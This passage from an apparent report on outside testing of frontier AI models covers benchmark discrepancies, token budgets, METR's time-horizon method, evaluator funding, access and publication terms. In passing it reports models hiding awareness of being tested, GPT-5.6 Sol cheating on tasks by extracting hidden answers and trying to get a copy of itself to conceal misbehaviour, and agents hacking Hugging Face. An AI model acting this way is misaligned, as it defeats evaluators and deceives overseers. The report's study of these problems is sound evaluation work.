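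Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that traces are no longer enough. Its main evidence comes from Anthropic's study of an earlier Claude model, Mythos Preview. In 0.8% of cases, the model wrote that it might be in a test, but measurements of its activations indicated that it was aware of this without writing it in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Outside evaluators cannot repeat either experiment with ordinary access.

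Apollo asks developers to give evaluators, at a minimum, raw reasoning traces, activations, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a developer has a method for making its model less aware of being tested, Apollo wants evaluators to be able to use it too. It also wants evaluators to have access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it.

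The demand for equal access is the most persuasive of these. If a company needed activations to reach a conclusion about a model, outsiders cannot properly confirm it from outputs alone. The case for giving every evaluator activations by default is weaker. Apollo specialises in this kind of test and would benefit from the access, the measurements are uncertain, and Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high theft risk. A developer could reduce that risk by running the evaluator's analysis on its own servers, so the weights never leave them.

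OpenAI already provides part of what Apollo wants. According to OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, it has given Apollo and METR reasoning traces since GPT-5. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and did not find evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models.

### What governments require

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Code of Practice sets out how signatories should do so. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of these evaluations. For monitoring after release, it also requires signatories to give outside evaluators the model's reasoning traces and access to the versions with the fewest safeguards. These commitments cover dangers such as biological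 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so they do not entitle an institute like Epoch to test a model's mathematics.

Hurel and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release and made voluntary testing agreements with developers. Since 2025 its work has focused on national security. Apollo Research suggests that the government could also set access standards under the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 when it buys AI for high-stakes uses. The federal agreements cover the government's own tests, so First Proof and Epoch still have to negotiate with developers for access to anything beyond the public model.

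## What outside testers add to a company's own results

Developers usually publish scores for a new model before outsiders can try it. Once outsiders have access, they can repeat the measurement, and their results sometimes differ widely from the developer's. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published a result of about 10% for the released model, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*.

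### Why o3 scored 25% and later 10%

OpenAI had qualified its figure from the start. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company got the result internally with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model could do an unusually large amount of computing on each problem. According to a TechCrunch report reposted by Business Ghana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's.

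Epoch tested a different model, probably with much less computing, on a different set of questions. ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 on its own puzzles, and the results show how much the model and the amount of computing can matter. The December version scored 76% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 88% when ARC Prize lifted the limits on computing. The released version scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had released a different model and that customers could not get the December level of computing. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, as Candid.Technology reported.

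The extra computing alone accounts for the 12-point rise from 76% to 88%. The larger drop to 53% came with both a new model and less computing. The December version may also have had an advantage on these puzzles, since OpenAI said it had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

The change of questions can explain only part of the drop in o3's FrontierMath score from OpenAI's 25.2% to Epoch's 10%. OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, so its score means about 45 correct answers. Epoch used 290 problems. If these included all 180 earlier ones, and the released o3 solved the same 45 but none of the new ones, it would still have scored 15.5%. That is higher than Epoch's result even after allowing for its margin of error of about 3.5 points, so differences in the model or the computing power used must also have contributed.

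Epoch AI lists a more powerful harness, more computing power and a different set of problems as possible reasons for the gap, but it took no part in OpenAI's run and cannot say how much each contributed. OpenAI could have found out by running the December model on the 290 problems with Epoch's harness. Epoch's result was still useful to customers because it scored the version of o3 they could use.

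### How cheating changed METR's estimates

A score can also be too high because the model cheated, and somebody has to examine its work to find out. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its more than one hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours can be written as

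1 / ( 1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ ),

where *h* is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag attempts that may involve reward hacking, and several people then review the flagged attempts. After such a review, METR cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. OpenAI gives both figures in its advice to outside evaluators and presents the correction as good practice. Both estimates were METR's, so the case does not show that OpenAI had exaggerated.

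A fairly small change in the success rate can halve the horizon. If β is 1, a model with a 13-hour horizon succeeds on 62% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 6-hour horizon succeeds on 43%. Reviewers could therefore halve the estimate by disqualifying nearly a third of the successes on such tasks.

By June 2026 cheating had become such a problem that METR considered none of its time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

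The choice also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR adds that the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the estimate partly depends on how the evaluator wrote the test.

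### Tests that stop too early

Outsiders can also underestimate a model by giving it too few tokens. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gain of up to 59% from using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in simulated attacks on two computer networks. One of these attacks takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of them, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. A 59% gain would raise that to about 15.6.

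The harness can have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's own hacking tests when the harness used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session while keeping the information the model still needs. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

A larger token budget helps models much more in some subjects than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five tests.

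| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
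| HealthBench (Hard) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result suggests that Epoch's limit of one million tokens may hide some of what models can do, but the evidence is thin. McFadyen and colleagues tested only 12 problems and give the gain as 11.7 ± 11.0 points. Some of that gain may come from repeated tries, because they let models submit up to 999 answers and counted an attempt as a success if any was right, whereas Epoch accepts one answer. The two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving with more tokens, so a fixed limit may hide more as models advance.

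An evaluator can easily count how many failed attempts ended at the token limit. Such failures are weak evidence that the model lacked the ability. In a joint testing exercise, one model had reached the limit on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

A larger token budget is affordable for a single attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and always less than $60. The total rises quickly because evaluators have to run many tasks several times each. Returns also diminish, since each doubling of the budget raised success rates in AISI's tests by roughly the same amount.

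AISI has also deliberately used a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple harness understate what models can do, but they keep time horizons measurable and comparable between models. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

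### Maximum performance and fair comparison

OpenAI's advice separates two claims that a score might support. The first is that a model can do a certain kind of task when the test draws out its best credible performance. To support this claim, the evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, and report what the attempts cost. The second is that one model outperforms another under the same conditions. For this, the evaluator should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models, with either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance.

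OpenAI's 25% for o3 supports a claim about what the model can do, while Epoch's 10% is more useful for comparing o3 with other models. AISI's runs with a low token limit are also useful for comparison, and its runs with 100 million tokens come closer to showing what a model can do. Confusion arises when a developer compares its own model's best result with a rival's result from a standard test.

Even a shared token budget may not be entirely fair, because models differ in how well they use extra tokens. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. Readers could then compare two models at the same budget and see whether either was still improving when the test stopped. This costs more than a single run at a low limit, but it is the better practice where evaluators can afford it.

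The choice of a shared harness can also favour one company's models. OpenAI suggests its own open-source coding tool, Codex CLI, as an example of a fixed harness for comparing coding agents. Testing OpenAI's models with Codex makes sense because many customers will use it too. In a comparison with Claude, however, Codex might suit OpenAI's models better, so evaluators should try more than one harness.

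### Skills a company could hire

Much of what outside testers do requires expertise rather than independence. A developer could hire mathematicians to write problems, engineers to build a better harness, or reviewers to look for cheating. OpenAI's staff found many of the errors in FrontierMath, and the company recruited former medallists to grade its model's Olympiad proofs.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* contains a good example of such expertise. xAI, the company that makes Grok 4, had reported higher scores on two school mathematics contests when the model could run Python. One problem in the AIME, an American contest, is to find how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. Students have to find a pattern because they cannot check hundreds of millions of cases by hand, but a short program can do the counting.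 The review concludes that xAI should not have included scores with Python for these contests, though anyone at xAI who knew the contests could have made the same point.

Experts who work for a company can tell their managers that a score is misleading, but the company decides whether to publish what they find.

### What depends on being an outsider

An outsider with no model of its own to favour can apply one protocol to rival companies' models. OpenAI could test Anthropic's public models too, but it would know much more about how to get good results from its own. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that developers often take rivals' scores from published leaderboards. When they do, their comparisons depend on outsiders' work.

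The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how unstable such a comparison can be. OpenAI's page first listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, or 36 of 41 problems. About three hours later it listed 78% (32 problems), and the next day 83% (34 problems). Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead grew from four problems to eight and then shrank to six. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the page would show its best estimate of each available model's performance. Some changes on other tests favoured Anthropic, so the episode is not good evidence of deliberate manipulation, but it does show why readers need a comparison that no competitor maintains.

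Outside testers can also compare companies, because they can get confidential access that rivals are unlikely to give one another. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

Outside testers have less reason to hide a model's failures than its developer does. When Epoch AI reported GPT-5.4 Pro's record on FrontierMath, it also reported that the model had solved none of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The model had made some new observations about one of them, but the problem's author had expected these and considered them relatively uninteresting. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 on ARC-AGI-1 at the high reasoning setting, the model answered only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left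 the result off its leaderboard because the model had answered too few tasks, and it warned that those tended to be the easier ones.

A developer could report failures as fully as outside testers do, and OpenAI disclosed the number of problems it had attempted in October 2026. But a developer that waits to see its results before deciding whether to publish them can withhold bad ones. Outsiders' records have gaps too. METR warns that its list of time horizons is incomplete because its capacity is limited, and in May 2026 the list had no estimate for GPT-5.5.

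The third advantage is that someone other than the developer grades the answers. This matters most where grading takes judgment. For example, outside specialists helped persuade OpenAI that one of its First Proof answers was wrong. xAI graded its own model's proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and announced a score of 62%. Epoch prefers the method of MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions. MathArena's graders use a standard rubric and do not know which model wrote each solution. A company that grades its own model could at least publish the marking guide beforehand and the solutions afterwards.

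Developers sometimes have a say in outside organisations' reports. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says their review did not change any of its conclusions.

### Where internal teams have the advantage

A developer's staff usually know best how to get good work out of their model. When MathArena tested Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model scored 12%, and many of its responses gave only a final answer. xAI then supplied a short prompt that it had used in training. With that prompt, Grok 4 scored 21% and wrote longer answers that looked more like proofs. MathArena published both results. The 12% score is a fairer comparison with models that received no special prompt, while the 21% score is a better estimate of what Grok 4 could do. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators guidance on how to get the best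 performance from its models.

Internal teams also avoid many of the technical problems that outsiders face. In July 2025, Epoch's requests to Grok 4 failed on 8 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4, and Epoch's rules generally counted these as wrong. The model scored 2%, or one correct answer. It is very unlikely that it would have solved all eight, but doing so would have raised its score to 19%, which shows how little an outsider can conclude when the connection keeps failing. Epoch also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, through a separate company to protect its questions. Requests failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, which made the result less precise.

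Developers also have more time to test. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement, and has to set up access and learn how the model behaves before the main test. A developer can test a model throughout training and repeat a run when something looks wrong. It also sees how the model behaves in daily use inside the company. OpenAI shared some incidents from this internal use with METR for METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An outsider who ran only a fixed set of tasks might never have seen these attempts.

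### Reading one score

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a score as an estimate of how often a model succeeds with a particular set of tasks, harness and budget, rather than as a fixed property of the model. On this view, the 97.6% that OpenAI and Epoch each reported for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 estimates how often the model solves those problems with the harness and budget used.

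Epoch began its run on 30 August 2026, four days before the launch. OpenAI acknowledges that its published scores may come from models slightly different from the ones in ChatGPT, so customers might get slightly different results. Epoch's run used the 41 private problems in version 2 of Tier 4, so comparing its score with results from before the June 2026 corrections would be misleading.

In Epoch AI's standard harness, a model can run Python but cannot search the web, and it can use up to one million tokens per problem. Astra achieved its score there at a medium reasoning setting, so the result is unlikely to have depended on an exceptional amount of computing, unlike o3's 25%, which probably did. Epoch tried several settings and this was the best result, so luck may have helped slightly.

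A program grades the final answers. It applies the same standard to every developer's model but does not check the reasoning. With 40 of 41 answers correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to just under 100%. Together, these details support the claim that, shortly before its release, Astra could find the correct final answer to nearly all of these problems with Python and at most a million tokens for each.

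## Funding, selection and the right to publish

Epoch AI's score for Astra matches the 97.6% OpenAI reported, which makes OpenAI's figure more credible even though OpenAI had paid Epoch to build the test. How much the payment matters depends on what else OpenAI controlled. A developer can influence an outside test by paying for it, choosing who carries it out, setting its terms, or deciding what the public can read.

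| | OpenAI's external testing programme | Epoch AI's FrontierMath | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI, though some testers decline | OpenAI | AI companies and foundations, through donations and grants |
| Who chooses the tester? | OpenAI | Epoch started the project and looked for a funder | The organisers appointed themselves, and companies decide whether to enter |
| Who sets the terms? | OpenAI decides on access, and testers choose their methods | Epoch | First Proof |
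| Who decides what to publish? | OpenAI, for tests of unreleased models | Epoch for the scores, OpenAI for the problems it owns | First Proof, which publishes everything |

A tester can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. In the double-blind trial of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AVERI took no payment and graded the responses itself, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and nobody published a score, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model was. The partners mainly wanted to try out the method, which they described in detail.

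### What OpenAI's testers agree to

OpenAI offers all its outside testers money or free use of its models, and some decline. No payment depends on the result. OpenAI binds testers to secrecy. It also reviews their reports to protect confidential information and correct factual errors. Reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have come out after such a review.

The contract extracts published alongside these rules give OpenAI broader powers. Under one extract, testers may use their work for research or teaching if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. The extract sets no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing. It also makes everything an unreleased model produces confidential, along with whatever testers create with it. Another extract makes the contract's terms confidential, so testers who signed it could not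 tell readers what they had agreed to.

OpenAI's control weakens once a model is public. Under a further extract, researchers may publish non-commercial work based on the released version without approval, and confidentiality ends after two years for everything except trade secrets. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared eight developers in late 2025 and found that OpenAI lets testers publish freely if they run their tests independently on the released model. A tester who objects to OpenAI's edits can therefore repeat the work on the released model and publish it, unless the result depended on reasoning traces or a version without safeguards, which the public never gets.

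Many readers see only the summary in OpenAI's own safety report. OpenAI lets the tester check this summary for factual errors but has the final say over what it includes.

OpenAI also influences how outsiders carry out their tests. In May 2026 it advised evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool. An evaluator who wants to stay neutral can publish that result alongside one from a standard harness, as ARC Prize did with Astra.

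### Terms at other developers

According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which relies partly on the companies' answers to a survey, Anthropic lets testers publish their reports after it has reviewed and possibly redacted them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic named Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as testers and published its own summary of their findings. The comparison does not cover whether Anthropic paid them.

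Google DeepMind pays outside testers for their time and lets them choose their methods, but does not name them. It collects their data and analyses, and its own experts rate how serious the problems are and write the reports. This is the weakest arrangement for readers, who cannot ask the unnamed testers whether they agree with the report.

xAI did not name its testers either, though it said they could publish after a review. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported the most liberal rule, under which testers need no approval once the model is out. For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of outside testing.

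Outsiders can rarely check such statements against the contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate the terms individually and keep them confidential. The paper treats OpenAI's publication of extracts as a step towards standard terms.

### First Proof's rules about money

First Proof asked for donations from the companies whose systems it was considering testing. To limit this conflict of interest, it accepts only unconditional donations from companies and restricts how it spends them. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the donations pay for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including funding for referees. None of the money goes to the editorial board or the directors, and Harvard FAS reports that they received no compensation.

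The most important of these rules is keeping company money away from the editors, because they decide the final grades and, unlike the referees, know which system wrote each solution.

First Proof sought foundation grants so it could also test systems from teams with no company behind them. In the second batch, the three academic harnesses used about $9,000 worth of computing. First Proof's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund, which the trading firm XTX Markets funds. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was also considering a contribution at the time of the second batch.

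Mathematicians who contributed problems to the second batch promised not to work or consult for an AI company from March to September 2026. The ban therefore continued for more than three months after the results appeared on 10 June. It makes it harder for a company to reward a helpful author with a job straight away, but an author could still hope for one in October. Abouzaid and colleagues do not mention a similar condition for referees, who have more direct influence on the scores. The anonymous labels give some protection in the referees' case.

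Entrants also had to let First Proof publish the output, logs and code on a fixed date, so developers had to commit to publication before they knew their results. Without such a rule, the published record can be misleading even if every score is correct. Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of a certain kind, and its developer allows publication of a ten-problem test only if the model solves at least six. The published scores would average about 6.6 rather than five.

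### Which companies took part

Companies can still decline to enter a test that requires them to commit in advance. Howlett writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both attempted First Proof's first batch, but only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the stricter rules of the second. Anthropic gave money but did not submit a model, though it did enter the third batch in October, as did OpenAI. First Proof lists no entry from Google for that batch.

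Google may have stayed out of First Proof's second batch because it expected a poor score, but the rules may also have deterred it. They excluded Aletheia, its strongest system for mathematics, and required entrants to let First Proof publish their logs, which a developer may worry would help rivals. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered, so they cannot judge from Google's absence whether its models would have done poorly or matched OpenAI's.

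A developer cannot keep a public model out of such a test entirely, because other teams can build systems on it. ProofCouncil used some Gemini and Claude models alongside OpenAI's in the second and third batches. In the second batch, however, the main evidence about Gemini came from the damaged run of Princeton's Momus. OpenAI, by contrast, supplied a contact person and the prompt for its own model.

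Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models that failed all ten problems in the preliminary trials. These scores are a poor substitute for an official result because the models had only 30 minutes.

Refusals were easier to see within the third batch, where First Proof's results chart uses a dashed outline to mark each problem that Anthropic's Siege declined. The chart does not show companies that stay out altogether. First Proof could change this by publishing a list of the companies it invited and their replies.

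### Does developers' money distort the results?

A tester has reasons to go easy on a client even if the fee is the same for good and bad results, because the client may offer more work. If each report leads to another contract with probability *r*, the tester can expect

*r* / (1 − *r*)

further contracts. Suppose that mild reports lead to another contract 90% of the time and harsh ones 50% of the time. A tester who is always mild can expect nine more contracts, and one who is always harsh can expect one. The percentages are invented, but they show why a ban on result-based fees is not enough.

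Needing access to models creates the same pressure as funding, even for evaluators who refuse payment. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a developer's goodwill to test its future models, so they may avoid findings that could put that goodwill at risk.

The small number of clients makes the problem worse. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator would need at least seven developers paying equal amounts to stay below 15%. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, only five of the eight developers reported any outside testing. If all five paid the same evaluator equally, each would provide 20% of its income. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators may need clients outside the frontier companies.

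Koivula and Tlaie (2025) explain in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that individual testers can also have conflicts of interest. Some own shares in an AI company they used to work for, and others may later take a job at a company they have tested. They give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They say research on financial auditing has found that such incentives bias auditors' conclusions in favour of management.

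The main argument for accepting developers' money is that hard tests need funding and few others are willing to provide it. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Even Koivula and Tlaie, who want to end direct payments, describe philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. Governments fund some testing, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about £66 million a year, concentrates on dangers rather than research mathematics. There is also a case for making companies pay. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that works with frontier developers, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private businesses.

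Disclosure and fixed rules can also limit the harm. If readers know who paid, they can examine the result more critically. If a program grades the answers, the tester has little room to be lenient. Epoch could not favour OpenAI by accepting a 25-digit number with one wrong digit, whereas a referee has to judge whether a gap in a proof is minor or major. Financial auditing therefore resembles reviews of a company's safety practices more than it resembles FrontierMath. But a tester can still favour a client when it chooses problems, sets token limits or decides when to publish a report.

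The published results show little sign of favouring funders. Epoch reported a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI had, and ranked a Claude model above GPT-5.5 on a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. Epoch also published Astra's 3% score on unsolved problems two days before OpenAI launched the model. If Epoch had signed a contract like the ones in OpenAI's extracts, OpenAI must have approved that unflattering figure. OpenAI did approve METR's report on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. First Proof published its referees' criticism of ChatGPT and a low score for Anthropic's harness, although both companies had donated.

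These examples have an important weakness as evidence because they include only reports that reached the public. Nobody outside the organisations involved can count the reports that a tester toned down or a developer blocked.

The harm is easier to document where a developer controlled the terms or the publication. FrontierMath's launch announcement did not mention OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had the right to approve disclosure. In August 2026 three researchers published an independent review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' messages from about 1,300 transcripts. But according to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. This was a serious omission, because OpenAI reported the day the review came out that training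 had reinforced some of the cheating.

Public funding does not solve this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute does not depend on OpenAI for money, but it could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards because OpenAI had sent it a faulty configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. On present evidence, developers have more often limited what outsiders can find out and publish than bought better scores.

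### Standards for evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has proposed the least. In August 2025 it listed the features of a good outside assessment, including sound methods, relevant expertise, suitable access and good security. The list describes what the Forum's members do or are considering, rather than setting standards for them. The Forum calls for "sustainable funding models" but does not propose one, and it sets no rules about who may approve a report. It allows a company's own staff to carry out some of these assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that normally do the testing. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, do not count a company's internal auditors as independent.

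In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum and issued its first standard, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard forbids payments that depend on results and lets evaluators choose their own methods. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and any limits on their access or right to publish. Such a disclosure rule would have required Epoch to reveal OpenAI's role at the launch of FrontierMath.

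The standard is voluntary, and neither Epoch nor First Proof was among the founders. OpenAI's stated policy already meets the rule on payments. With disclosure, OpenAI would keep its right to approve reports, but readers would at least know that it had used that right.

Governments have also begun to issue guidance for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) on behalf of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union.

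### Auditing the auditors

Voluntary standards do not settle who will act when an evaluator breaks them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. A government would approve the body's standards. The body would accredit AI auditors and inspect their work, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat it. It would fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. People from outside AI and auditing would hold a significant share of the seats on its board, to keep either industry from controlling it.

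They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and public registers of financial interests. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them, because a total ban might exclude too many of the few qualified experts. Until there is a law, independent watchdogs could publish reports at least quarterly on the amount and quality of auditing.

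Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, founded AVERI to promote independent safety audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Many of his co-authors also work for organisations that test AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Epoch, some of which would gain work if audits became compulsory. This is a reason to have people from outside the field help design the system, though it does not make the argument wrong.

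The oversight body remains a proposal, but an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent audit each year from 2028 and publish a summary. The audits will check whether developers comply with safety rules, not whether their mathematics scores are right. Much of the conflict of interest remains, because developers commission their own auditors.

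### Pooled and public money

Koivula and Tlaie propose that a shared fund, rather than the developers, choose and pay the testers. Each large AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would be about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. They had safety tests in mind, but the sums are large compared with the cost of a mathematics benchmark. A $10 million contribution would pay for more than 40 projects the size of Epoch's $220,000 attempt to solve Erdős's problems with Astra.

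An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. Testers who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. The fund would settle who pays testers and who chooses them, but developers would still control access to their models.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. In August, Brundage still suggested pooled funding, along with a simpler rule that companies under audit "can pay but not select". AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such free use counts as a form of payment under OpenAI's own rules.

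Some benchmark builders have adopted parts of these ideas. ARC Prize took donations from five AI companies for ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark doesn't depend on a single developer, as FrontierMath did. ARC Prize has also set up an independent panel of academics to audit how it verifies scores. First Proof also takes money from rival companies, along with foundation grants.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a public alternative. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers submit models for testing on data they have not seen. NIST warns that the first version has too few datasets and tasks to predict how models will perform in general. The programme's participation requirements apply to every entrant, so no developer can negotiate special terms, but taking part is voluntary.
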